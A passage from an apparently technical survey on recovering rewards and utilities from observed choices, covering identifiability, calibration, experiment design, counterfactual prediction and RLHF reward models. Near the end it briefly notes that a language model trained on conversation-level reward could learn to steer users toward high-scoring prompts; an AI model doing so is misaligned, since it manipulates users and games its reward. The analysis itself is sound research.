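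For the agent whose choices depend on β × w, fixing β at 2 makes the best-fitting w equal to 0.5, with no loss of fit. Every other positive β also has a w that fits equally well, so the profile is flat and the interval for β has no upper limit. For the commuter who always takes the train, the interval has a lower limit but no upper one. For the landowner who accepts 73% of offers, the values that fit form two separate intervals, from about 0.56 to 0.66 and from about 0.84 to 0.94. Changing a parameter's units rescales its interval but does not affect which values fit.

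The method can fail if the search in the second step gets stuck on a poor fit, and the threshold may be inaccurate near boundaries and singular points. It is also slow for large models because every point on the profile requires another fit. Wang and Hao propose a faster calculation that uses only derivatives at the best fit. In a model of cell signalling, it classified parameters the same way as profile likelihood. But it is still local, so it would not find the landowner's second discount factor.

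### Sampling the posterior and comparing it with the prior

A Bayesian observer can draw many sets of parameters from the posterior and examine them together. The draws follow curved ridges and include points near separate maxima if the sampling algorithm reaches them. An algorithm that takes small steps may stay near one maximum, so it helps to start several runs far apart. Weak directions also slow sampling, because steps short enough for the strong directions take a long time to cover the weak ones.

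Researchers often plot the posterior draws for two parameters at a time, but *DegenDetector* (Tirapongprasert and Ho, 2026) warns that such plots can miss relationships among more than two. If the choices fix the sum of ten weights that are otherwise equally uncertain, each pair has a correlation of only −1/9, which is hard to see in a plot, even though any nine weights determine the tenth. The eigenvectors of the posterior covariance matrix would reveal this relationship.

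Comparing the posterior with the prior shows how much the choices have contributed to the estimates. The observer can compare the widths of the two distributions for each parameter and each combination of interest, then repeat the analysis with a wider prior. When the choices fix only the product β × w, a narrow prior on β makes both parameters look well determined. Widening that prior widens the posteriors of both parameters but hardly changes the posterior of their product.

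### Recovery and calibration with simulated agents

A recovery test, like those of Schaaf and colleagues, can reveal problems that the Hessian at one estimate does not. The simulated agents should face the same situations and make as many choices as the real ones, and their parameters should cover the whole plausible range. The analyst should check the errors across that range as well as on average. In Helzner's simulations, the estimates of sensitivity had little average bias, but they tended to be too low for highly sensitive agents and too high for insensitive ones, because the prior pulled the estimates towards its centre.

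Simulation-based calibration is a related test of whether a Bayesian calculation gives correct posteriors.

1. Draw a true set of parameters from the prior.
2. Simulate choices from it.
3. Fit the model and draw a sample from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the posterior draws of a parameter lie below its true value. This gives the true value's rank.
5. Repeat many times, and check that every rank occurs about equally often.

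A model can pass this test even when the choices are uninformative. If they contained no information, the posterior would equal the prior. The true value would be another draw from the same distribution, equally likely to have any rank, so the model would pass. Helzner's model passed for sensitivity, beliefs and utilities in 999 simulations, even though the choices barely narrowed the joint posterior for beliefs and utilities. That posterior could still have been correct, because weak data should leave it wide.

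Testing parameters one at a time can also miss errors in their joint distribution. Suppose a faulty algorithm gives the right distribution for the tenant's weight on area and for the weight on rooms, but loses the correlation between them. Both weights would pass the test, but if each has a prior standard deviation of 1, after 1,000 choices the algorithm would give their sum a standard deviation of about 0.4 instead of 0.06. Helzner suggests developing tests that rank combinations of parameters. Applying the procedure to the sum would expose this error.

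### Searching for degeneracies as formulas

Two tools from 2026 look for formulas that describe which parameters trade off. DegenDetector, the tool by Tirapongprasert and Ho, starts from posterior draws. It measures the statistical dependence between each pair of parameters and ranks groups of parameters by the total. For the highest-ranked groups, it looks for simple functions that satisfy

$$g_1(\theta_1) + g_2(\theta_2) + \dots + g_k(\theta_k) = c$$

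for nearly all the draws. It adjusts one function at a time and scores the result by how far the draws lie from the fitted surface. A separate mode takes logarithms first, so that it can find products and powers.

Tirapongprasert and Ho tested DegenDetector on 25,225 posterior draws from measurements of the cosmic microwave background. Physicists already knew that these data mainly fix the density of matter multiplied by the cube of the expansion rate. DegenDetector recovered this relationship, with an exponent of about 2.95 on the expansion rate, without any information about the physics.

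*The Degeneracy Distillery* (Makinen, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) starts from simulations instead, so its method needs no observed data. Neural networks first estimate the Fisher information at every parameter value. Another network then looks for new coordinates in which the information matrix is close to the identity everywhere, and a search program approximates those coordinates with short formulas. On a standard test problem with a curved ridge, the method recovered the correct formulas, and the new coordinates reduced the number of simulations needed for later inference by up to a factor of ten.

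The formulas can mislead, however. One of their examples is a heater whose temperature depends only on voltage × current, which has the same form as β × w. With both quantities between 1 and 2, the method returned coordinates based on the sum and the difference. The sum is a reasonable approximation over this range, but it is the same for a voltage of 1 and a current of 2 as for 1.5 and 1.5, although the second pair gives 12.5% more power.

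Makinen and colleagues acknowledge that no invertible change of coordinates can remove separate maxima or resolve an exact degeneracy, and that the method becomes difficult with about a hundred parameters or more. The method also assumes that posteriors are roughly Gaussian.

DegenDetector can describe an exact degeneracy if the prior keeps the posterior finite. Its formulas must be sums of functions of single parameters, before or after taking logarithms, so they can express β × w but not an expected utility such as p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ when both the probabilities and the utilities are unknown. Because it ranks groups of parameters by the dependence between pairs, it could also miss the ten weights with a fixed sum. Neither paper tests its tool on records of choices.

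## Ways to enlarge the recoverable subspace

To learn about a null direction, an observer has to see choices that depend on it, and this usually means changing the situation in which the agent chooses. The information in separate choices adds up. If an agent with fixed rewards makes n₁ choices in one setting and n₂ in another, the total is

$$I_{\text{total}} = n_1 I_1 + n_2 I_2$$

where I₁ and I₂ are the average information per choice in each setting. Neither matrix has a negative eigenvalue, so what one setting reveals cannot cancel what the other reveals. A direction is null for the combined record only if it is null in both settings. The commuter's half-price fare worked in this way.

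### Swapping where L and R lead

In the S-A-B example, the softmax agent's choice in S depends only on D = r(S,L) − r(S,R) + 0.9(r(A) − r(B)). Suppose the observer swaps the destinations, so that L now leads to B and R to A. The choice then depends on

$$D' = r(S,L) - r(S,R) - 0.9\,\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

Half the sum of D and D′ is r(S,L) − r(S,R), and their difference divided by 1.8 is r(A) − r(B). The observer can now tell whether the agent prefers A to B.

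Before the swap, five different reward functions all predicted that the agent would take L 73% of the time. After the swap, an agent that enjoys taking L still does so 73% of the time, while an agent that enjoys being in A takes L only 27% of the time. An agent that dislikes L but took it to reach A now almost never does. But an agent that dislikes R still behaves exactly like one that enjoys L, and an agent that dislikes B behaves exactly like one that enjoys A.

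For the agent that enjoys A, observing both layouts also raises the rank of the information matrix from one to two. Two episodes in the original layout give a matrix with eigenvalues 1.42, 0, 0 and 0, while one episode in each layout gives 0.79, 0.64, 0 and 0.

The two remaining null directions add the same amount to r(S,L) and r(S,R), or the same amount to r(A) and r(B). No other change in where L and R lead can reach them. If L leads to A with probability p and R leads to A with probability q, then

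$$D = r(S,L) - r(S,R) + 0.9\,(p-q)\,\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

which always depends on the same two differences. Whatever the agent does, it collects one reward in S and one in either A or B. The observer could learn r(A) and r(B) separately by letting R end the episode at once, provided that ending it is worth zero to the agent. The other direction would remain, because every episode would still include exactly one action in S.

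A second layout that barely differs from the first adds little information. If L led to A 95% of the time and R led to B 95% of the time, one episode in this layout and one in the original would give a second eigenvalue of about 0.0009 instead of 0.64. The observer would need almost 700 times as many episodes to learn the weaker combination as precisely.

### When two environments are enough

In environments that run forever, two can be enough to determine the whole reward function up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove this for softmax agents when the two environments are what they call value-distinguishing. A potential-shaping change with potential w has no effect on behaviour in the first environment. It also has no effect in the second only if it is a potential-shaping term there, with some potential w̃:

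$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

The environments are value-distinguishing if this is possible only when w or w̃ is constant. They can differ in their dynamics, their discount factors or both, and the observed policies can come from one agent or from two agents with the same rewards. With n states and k actions, the condition has nk equations but only 2n unknowns, so it usually holds if the actions' effects vary enough.

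*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this condition into a calculation. Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, and let E be the identity matrix. The observer builds

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} E-\gamma T_{a_1} & E-\tilde\gamma \tilde T_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ E-\gamma T_{a_k} & E-\tilde\gamma \tilde T_{a_k} \end{pmatrix}$$

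and computes its rank. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. The 2n columns stand for the free state values in the two environments, and the missing 1 is the added constant.

Suppose a house has two rooms, and an agent can stay where it is or switch rooms. Two agents with the same four rewards live in identical houses but have different discount factors, γ and γ̃. M then has rank 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1, so their behaviour determines the rewards up to a constant. To find them, let Δ and Δ̃ be the difference in value between the rooms for each agent. Equating the rewards that Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues gives for the two agents leads to

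$$(1-\gamma)\Delta - (1-\tilde\gamma)\tilde\Delta = c_1, \qquad \tilde\gamma\tilde\Delta - \gamma\Delta = c_2$$

where c₁ and c₂ are known combinations of the logarithms of the observed choice probabilities. The solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{\tilde\gamma\, c_1 + (1-\tilde\gamma)\, c_2}{\tilde\gamma - \gamma}$$

Any error in the numerator is divided by the gap between the discount factors. Discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 multiply the error by 2.5, but 0.90 and 0.91 multiply it by 100. Cao and colleagues point out that the same is true in general, so in practice it matters how far the equations are from being degenerate.

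When transition probabilities are estimated, small errors can raise the rank of a matrix and make the test pass when it should fail. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts* gives a safer test. If the error in each transition matrix is at most ε (in spectral norm), the observer checks that the second smallest singular value of M exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. With four actions (k = 4) and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε.

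In a simulated grid with 100 squares, the agent moved at random 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. This difference was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. A difference in discount factor alone was also enough.

Some rewards stay hidden in every environment, such as a love of sunshine in an agent that cannot affect the weather. Even so, an observer who has watched the agent in two environments may be able to predict its behaviour in a third. The same paper proves that this is possible exactly when observing the agent in the third environment would reveal nothing new about its rewards. In a grid where wind pushes the agent around, the observer could not identify the reward from any number of environments. But after four environments with different winds, further ones revealed nothing more about the reward, and the observer could work out the right policy for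 other wind patterns.

### Experiments with an optimal agent

An agent that always chooses the best action gives the observer only inequalities, so two environments are usually not enough. Assuming that rewards depend only on the state, Amin and Singh show how few environments an observer with complete control over the dynamics would need.

1. Put the states in pairs, and let the agent either stay in its state or move to the other one in the pair. Its choice shows which it prefers. Each experiment tests every pair at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state.
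2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In every other state, let the agent either stay for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it gambles, make the gamble worse next time by raising α. If it stays, lower α.

If the agent is indifferent at some value of α, the state's reward is 1 − α, on a scale where the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. With 100 states, finding the best and worst takes about 7 experiments each, and 7 more locate every other reward to within 0.01. The number of experiments grows as the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the required precision. The gambles are so informative because each one depends on the agent's previous answers, unlike Helzner's lotteries, which barely improved the estimates of utility.

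Amin and Singh call such complete control unrealistic, and also study an observer who can choose only from a fixed set of environments. Their greedy rule picks the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of reward functions. They prove that the rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly the same volume. They tested it on mazes with 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best estimates from a single maze were off by more than 5 for the reward of at least one square.

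### Choosing environments by information gain

Villin and colleagues use the Hessian to choose environments for a softmax agent. In each round, the observer picks one set of dynamics P from a fixed list and watches m trajectories. The observer wants to find reward weights that work well for planning under every set of dynamics on the list. Villin and colleagues measure failure by the worst loss, which is the most value a planner using the estimated weights would lose in any of these environments, by the agent's own standards.

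Let H_P be the Hessian for dynamics P, and let H_k be the sum of the Hessians for the first k rounds. With high probability, the error e in the estimated weights satisfies

$$e^\top H_k\, e \le \varepsilon_k$$

where ε_k grows only logarithmically with k. This describes an ellipsoid around the estimate, which is narrow in directions that the observer has measured well and wide in the others. The loss from planning with the estimated weights under dynamics P is roughly proportional to eᵀH_P e. The information gain g_k(P) is the largest possible ratio of eᵀH_P e to eᵀH_k e, so the loss is at most about g_k(P) × ε_k. The observer therefore goes next to the environment with the largest information gain, where the possible loss is also greatest.

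Suppose the observer of the S-A-B agent has watched 100 episodes in the original layout and 10 in the swapped one. The information gains are 1/100 and 1/10, so the rule chooses the swapped layout until both have the same number of episodes. Suppose instead that there are ten layouts, nine of which work exactly like the original. An observer who cycled through them would spend 90% of the episodes on layouts of the original kind, but the rule would still divide the episodes equally between the two kinds.

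The method begins with a warm-up in which the observer cycles through all the environments. The ellipsoid is reliable only when the estimate is close enough to the true weights for the curvature to be similar at both points, which requires some information in every identifiable direction. The amount of information needed grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in a trajectory. The length of the warm-up also depends on the unknown weights, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the budget for it in their experiments.

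After the warm-up, the largest information gain shrinks in proportion to d/k, where d is the number of identifiable dimensions and k now counts only the later rounds. If the warm-up takes no more than half of the n rounds and m is not too large, the worst loss after all n rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{d_\star\, d}{nm}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where d⋆ is an effective dimension like the one Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use. Twice as many trajectories therefore halve the bound. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up, whereas for an observer who keeps cycling, the bound grows with that number. For dynamics that are not on the list, there is an extra error from directions that no listed environment informs, and more trajectories cannot reduce it.

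Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 new environments after 100 trajectories. In the evenly varied sets, all the environments differed from each other by about the same amount, while in the unevenly varied sets, some were much more alike than others.

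| How the observer chose environments | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier adaptive method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all of them | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the evenly varied sets, most of the benefit comes from using several environments, regardless of which ones. Choosing them carefully matters more when some are redundant.

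In a second test with 100 random mazes, the version without a warm-up needed 20 trajectories to do as well as cycling did with 100. This is the largest reported reduction, but the theoretical guarantee does not cover that version. The version with a warm-up caught up with it after about 60 trajectories. The rule often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The agent then wandered at random, which showed that it valued all reachable squares equally.

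These results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the observer knows the choice sensitivity, and that the agent follows the softmax rule optimally in every environment. If the agent deviates from optimal behaviour or the observer has the sensitivity wrong, the bounds gain an error proportional to the size of the deviation or mistake. The tests used only simulated agents.

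### When the observer is the agent's opponent

In a game, each player's behaviour is part of the other's environment, so a player can learn about an opponent by changing their own strategy. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a mixture of actions and a follower who responds to it by the softmax rule.

Suppose a ranger patrols site 1 with probability μ and site 2 otherwise. A poacher values the sites at v₁ and v₂ and loses c by choosing the one with the ranger. With a sensitivity of 1, the poacher's log-odds of choosing site 1 are

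$$v_1 - v_2 - c\,(2\mu - 1)$$

A ranger who always uses μ = 0.75 learns only v₁ − v₂ − 0.5c. If the poacher chooses each site equally often, v₁ − v₂ could be 1 with c = 2, or v₁ − v₂ could be 2 with c = 4. If the ranger moved to site 1 full-time, the poacher would go there 27% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. Trying a second value of μ would distinguish the two cases.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no fixed strategy lets the leader learn enough to be confident of playing well, no matter how many rounds it observes. Their method adds up the Fisher information from past rounds and chooses the next mixed strategy to add information where the total is lowest. The leader's loss from planning with the estimated rewards then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds after a warm-up. They also prove that no method can achieve a better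 rate in general.

This is slower than the 1/n rate of Villin and colleagues because the leader and the follower have different goals. When a planner acts for the agent, a small error in estimating the agent's rewards leaves the plan close to the agent's best one, so the loss is proportional to the square of the error. A leader's payoff can change in direct proportion to its error in predicting the follower. Halving the leader's loss therefore takes four times as many rounds, compared with twice as many at the 1/n rate.

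In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method roughly matched or beat all five alternatives, some of which had the advantage of learning from players already at an equilibrium. The simulated poacher responded honestly to each patrol. A real poacher who knew that the ranger was learning might try to mislead the ranger, like Clifton's negotiator who wants to seem tough.

### Decisions made under uncertainty

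An observer can sometimes get enough variation without intervening, because the agent already faces cases that differ in the right way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The loss is c for treating a patient who is not having one and 1 − c for failing to treat a patient who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating, so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c.

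Uncertain cases reveal a doctor's treatment threshold, c. If a doctor treats patients whose probability of a heart attack, q, is 21% but not those at 19%, c is about 0.2, so the doctor regards a missed heart attack as about four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If tests always gave a certain answer, q would be 0 or 1, and doctors with any value of c between 0 and 1 would make the same decisions.

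Laidlaw and Russell prove that estimating c to within ε takes a number of decisions proportional to

$$\frac{1}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

where p_c is the density of cases with probabilities near the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and a precision of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 decisions. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many. Each decision gives only an inequality, but the cases vary enough for the inequalities to close in on c. Observers who could choose the cases themselves would need only about seven, since they could halve the range each time.

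The method also works for some doctors who make systematic mistakes. If a doctor ignores certain test results but otherwise decides as well as possible, an observer who knows which results the doctor ignores can still recover c exactly. Under a further smoothness condition, the observer can recover c without knowing which results the doctor ignores.

However, the observer has to know the true probabilities, and the doctor must not misjudge them in some other way. If the doctor thinks that patients with a 10% risk have a 20% risk, a doctor with c = 0.2 will start treating at 10%. The observer will then conclude that c is 0.1, and that the doctor regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

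### Recovering a utility function of unknown form

The methods described so far estimate a fixed set of parameters. Economists have also studied whether an observer can recover a utility function without assuming a formula for it. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show that even when the estimated preferences are correct, the estimated utilities may not converge to the true ones as the observer sees more choices.

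Suppose v is the agent's true utility function, and the observer's k-th estimate is v/k plus a constant. Every estimate ranks the options as v does, so each one fits all the choices. But as k grows, the estimates approach a constant function, which describes an agent who is indifferent between all options.

For options that pay money, giving the smallest possible payment a utility of 0 and the largest a utility of 1 fixes the scale of utility. Chambers and colleagues prove that, on this scale, utility estimates converge whenever preference estimates do, provided the agent prefers more money to less. For agents who maximise expected utility under their own beliefs, the estimated beliefs converge too. They also prove that preference estimates converge given a suitable sequence of choices between pairs of options. These choices include lotteries with stated probabilities, which help to separate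 beliefs from utilities.

They also allow for mistakes. The chance of a mistake can vary almost arbitrarily between pairs of options, as long as it always stays below one half by some fixed margin. The observer picks the utility function that agrees with the most choices. If each option has d attributes, such as amounts of d goods, and utility never changes too steeply, the error is at most of order

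$$n^{-1/(2d)}$$

after n choices, provided that the set of possible preferences is not too complex. To halve this bound takes 16 times as many choices with two attributes and 256 times as many with four. Halving the standard error of a feature weight takes only four times as many. The bound may be pessimistic for particular agents, but it shows how much an observer gains by assuming a formula, if the formula is right.

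### Sparsity and low-rank assumptions

Observers can also narrow down the possible rewards by assuming that the reward function has a simple structure. This adds no information from the agent's behaviour, so the result is only as reliable as the assumption.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* enlarges the recoverable subspace for rewards that may change at every step. One assumption it considers is sparsity, meaning that the rewards rarely change. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. The paper proves that this gives the smallest possible number of changes.

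In a test on a 25-square grid, the rewards changed five times in 50 steps. The algorithm found all five changes when it had the exact policy, but needed 8 million trajectories to find them reliably from samples. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 it found about one. Since it looks for the fewest changes that fit the data, it tends to miss some when data are scarce.

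The other assumption is low rank, meaning that the reward at every step is a mixture of a few features unknown to the observer in advance. Minimising the number of features is hard, so the algorithm instead minimises a related quantity, the sum of the singular values of the matrix of rewards over time. In simulations, an agent's interest in two locations, home and water, varied over time. The method recovered both features, and the rewards it found predicted behaviour well in new grids with walls or sticky squares.

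In both tests, the simulated rewards had the structure that the method assumed. Behaviour can be evidence against such an assumption, for example when no constant reward fits a long interval. Even when a constant reward fits, potential shaping with a different potential at each step gives changing rewards that fit equally well. If a person's tastes drift gradually, the first method may represent this drift as a few sudden changes.

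### Costs and limits of changing people's circumstances

Combining environments works only if the agent's rewards stay the same and the agent understands the change. Suppose the S-A-B agent enjoys being in A but doesn't notice that the observer has swapped the destinations. It still takes L 73% of the time, so the observer concludes that it enjoys taking L and doesn't care whether it ends up in A or B. More episodes would make the observer more confident in this mistake until the agent noticed the swap. New circumstances can also change what people want.

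Experiments are easiest where the observer controls the surroundings. Villin and colleagues give the examples of a robotics laboratory that changes the weight of objects and a driving simulator that changes the road conditions. Such experiments mainly take up the time of the skilled people who demonstrate the task. A psychologist can similarly rebuild a mouse's maze. Other settings are harder to change. An economist can't rearrange a worker's career, and a hospital should not withhold test results to make a doctor's decisions more informative.

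Asking people what they would choose is cheaper. But Laidlaw and Russell warn that the answers may be biased, because people judge options differently when they read about them than when they experience them. People may also answer strategically, a possibility that Chambers and colleagues mention but leave out of their analysis.

Observers can also wait for circumstances to change on their own. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts* suggests watching one agent adapt to a changing environment, as often happens in economics and finance. The observer cannot choose which combinations of parameters the changes help identify, and has to assume that the agent's rewards stayed the same.

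Even an observer with unlimited control over the dynamics could not separate the scale of the rewards from the choice sensitivity, so they would have to get one of the two from another source.

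## What this means for learning values from observed choices

A machine that acts for a person will often face choices that the person was never observed making. A partly recovered utility function may still be good enough for those choices, depending on where its errors are.

Suppose a machine acts for the S-A-B agent. The agent cares only about being in A, but the machine estimates that the agent enjoys taking L. Both reward functions give D = 1. In the original layout, the machine takes L, which leads to A, so the wrong estimate does no harm. After L and R swap destinations, the machine still takes L because the estimated reward favours it, but L now leads to B, so the agent loses 1 unit of value in every episode.

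The error in the estimate is 1 for r(S,L), −1.111 for r(A) and zero for the other two rewards. In the original layout, these errors change the difference in value between L and R by 1 − 0.9 × 1.111 = 0. In the swapped layout, they change it by 1 + 0.9 × 1.111 = 2, which moves D′ from −1 to 1.

### When a recovered reward transfers

Each setting has its own recoverable subspace. For softmax agents with linear rewards, a reward recovered in one setting transfers safely to a second if the second setting's recoverable subspace lies inside the first's.

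1. With unlimited data, the only errors left are in the old setting's null directions, which are perpendicular to its recoverable subspace.
2. These errors are also perpendicular to any smaller subspace inside it.
3. They therefore have no effect on choices in the new setting.

If the new subspace does not lie inside the old one, some null direction of the old setting affects the agent's choices in the new setting. The estimate along that direction comes from a prior or a normalisation. The machine may still pick the right action, because a small error may not change which action ranks best.

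Weak directions cause a similar problem when data are limited. If e is the error in the weights and H′ is the Hessian of J* in the new setting, a softmax planner that uses the estimated weights loses about ½eᵀH′e in value. Suppose the letting agency uses its estimates from 1,000 choices to pick flats for the tenant. Among flats like those in the record, the tenant loses about 0.0005 per choice because of the error in the weight on ceiling height. Among flats whose ceiling heights vary ten times as much, the loss is about 0.05. If the agency starts choosing between cities, the loss from not knowing the weight on climate could be any size.

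Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an estimated reward can fail badly even when two environments identify the reward up to a constant. In their example, an agent prefers state 1 to state 0. Its actions don't affect where it goes in the first environment, and the only exception in the second is that one action in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by a small amount b. The two environments pass the rank test for any positive b. But when b is small, the agent acts almost at random in both, so a reward with the opposite sign fits nearly as well. With b = 0.01, a discount factor of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 1, the agent takes the better action in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, while the opposite reward predicts 49.8%. Telling the two apart by two standard errors takes about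 50,000 choices in that state. In a third environment, where the agent can stay in state 1 for good, a planner maximising the opposite reward would leave at every opportunity and spend half its time in state 0.

They replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. The potential-shaping changes for each environment form a subspace, and principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces point. The smallest is always zero, because both subspaces contain the added constant, so the useful one is the second, θ₂. If both observed agents are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, a planner who uses that reward in any environment loses at most

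$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where C depends on the problem. Halving a small angle makes this bound about four times as large. The bound is also loose, since for softmax agents 1/C can grow exponentially with the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). In simulations with a windy grid, rewards learned from one agent facing a north wind and another facing an east wind transferred better to new environments when the winds were stronger, which made the angle larger.

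A reward learned in a single environment can also transfer, but only to similar ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss by a term that grows with the square of the sine of the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. In the S-A-B example, if L now leads to A, and R to B, only 95% of the time, the true difference in value between L and R is 0.9. The machine's estimate is 1, so it still takes L.

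### Predictions that do not need the utility function

Economists call a prediction about changed circumstances a counterfactual. A counterfactual is identified if every utility function that fits the data gives the same prediction. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) derives an exact condition for identification.

Let r_a be the list of rewards for action a in every state, π_a the list of its probabilities, and J an anchor action. For a softmax agent with β = 1, the observed behaviour implies

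$$r_a = M_a\, r_J + \log \pi_a - M_a \log \pi_J, \qquad M_a = (E-\gamma T_a)(E-\gamma T_J)^{-1}$$

where E is the identity matrix and T_a holds the transition probabilities for action a. The anchor's rewards r_J are the numbers that behaviour leaves free. Now suppose a new policy changes each r_a to K_a r_a + g_a, where the analyst knows the matrix K_a and the vector g_a, and perhaps also changes the dynamics, so that M_a becomes M̃_a. Writing the same equation for the new situation and substituting gives

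$$(K_a M_a - \tilde M_a K_J)\, r_J + \text{known terms} = \log \tilde\pi_a - \tilde M_a \log \tilde\pi_J$$

The right-hand side contains the new choice probabilities. They do not depend on the unknown r_J exactly when K_aM_a = M̃_aK_J for every action.

A fixed bonus or tax meets this condition, because every K_a is then the identity and the dynamics stay the same. Removing an option also meets it, as long as the set of states and the dynamics of the remaining options do not change. A change in the dynamics usually does not meet it. A percentage change in some of the rewards usually fails too, because its size depends on the unknown level of those rewards. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only three kinds of change to the rewards meet the condition whatever the dynamics: adding known amounts, multiplying every reward by the same number, and adding the same amount to every reward.

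In the S-A-B example, if the observer adds a bonus of 0.5 for reaching A, D rises from 1 to 1.45, and all five reward functions that fitted the original behaviour predict that the agent will take L 81% of the time. If the observer instead doubles whatever the agent already gets from A, the prediction is 73% for an agent that enjoys taking L, 88% for one that enjoys being in A, and 99.9% for one that dislikes L but takes it to reach A.

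Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. Entering costs 9, leaving earns a scrap value of 10, and staying has a fixed cost of 5.5. An analyst cannot recover all three numbers from the firm's behaviour, so researchers usually set one to zero. The table gives the probability that the firm enters when demand is low.

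| Policy | True model | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry cost reduced by 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry cost reduced by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The two subsidies are the same for the real firm. Setting either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero gives a model that fits the original behaviour perfectly, but the estimated entry costs differ. With the scrap value set to zero, the estimate is −0.5, so reducing it by 10% makes entry slightly less attractive. With the fixed cost set to zero, the estimate is 113.5, so a 10% subsidy looks enormous.

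Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same problem in data on American farmland. One version of their model assumed that leaving land out of crops had no specific costs or benefits. The other dropped this assumption and used the resale prices of fields as evidence of their value to owners. Both versions predicted the same increase in cropland from a lasting 10% rise in crop returns, with an elasticity of 0.57. For a change resembling a fertiliser tax, the version with the assumption predicted a 32% increase in cropland, while the version with prices predicted a 16% decrease. They used the price data to reject the assumption, but this requires assuming that a field's price equals its value to the owner.

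An observer who cannot identify a counterfactual can still bound it. In the swapped S-A-B layout, D′ = D − 1.8(r(A) − r(B)), with D = 1. If the observer knows from another source that the agent's rewards for A and B differ by at most 0.5, D′ lies between 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so L is still the better action.

*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general method. The analyst states mild assumptions, such as positive entry costs, and a computer searches for the smallest and largest outcomes across all utility functions that satisfy them and fit the data. The possible new behaviours form a connected set, whose dimension the analyst can calculate from the rank of a matrix. If the policy rescales only one reward parameter, the set has at most one dimension, however many rewards are unknown.

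An earlier study of export subsidies found that subsidising export revenue gave the best return and subsidising the cost of entry gave the worst. Applying the method to that study showed that the ranking held when several of the study's assumptions were relaxed, but that it depended on assuming a firm's scrap value is the same in all circumstances. Without that assumption, subsidising entry could give the best return.

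### Reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers of language models often collect human judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. They train a reward model to predict these judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the standard version, which uses the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ is

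$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_1))}{\exp(r(x,y_1)) + \exp(r(x,y_2))} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

Adding any function c(x) of the prompt to every score multiplies the numerator and both terms of the denominator by exp(c(x)), which cancels. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 12 and 11. Every comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so the data leave one constant per prompt undetermined.

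This constant is harmless when the system only chooses among answers to a given prompt, but it can matter when someone compares scores across prompts. For example, a company that sends every answer with a negative score to a human reviewer would be relying partly on arbitrary constants. The constants also matter in conversations, where one answer can influence what the user asks next. Training that maximises the total score over a conversation may reward the language model for steering users towards prompts with high constants, even though no comparison showed that those prompts were better for anyone.

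Within a prompt, comparisons are informative only about the ways in which the answers differ. A typical reward model computes a list of features h(x, y) from the prompt and answer, and the score is a weighted sum of them, w·h(x, y). If the features stay fixed, the information in one comparison is

$$I = p(1-p)\,d\,d^\top, \qquad d = h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2)$$

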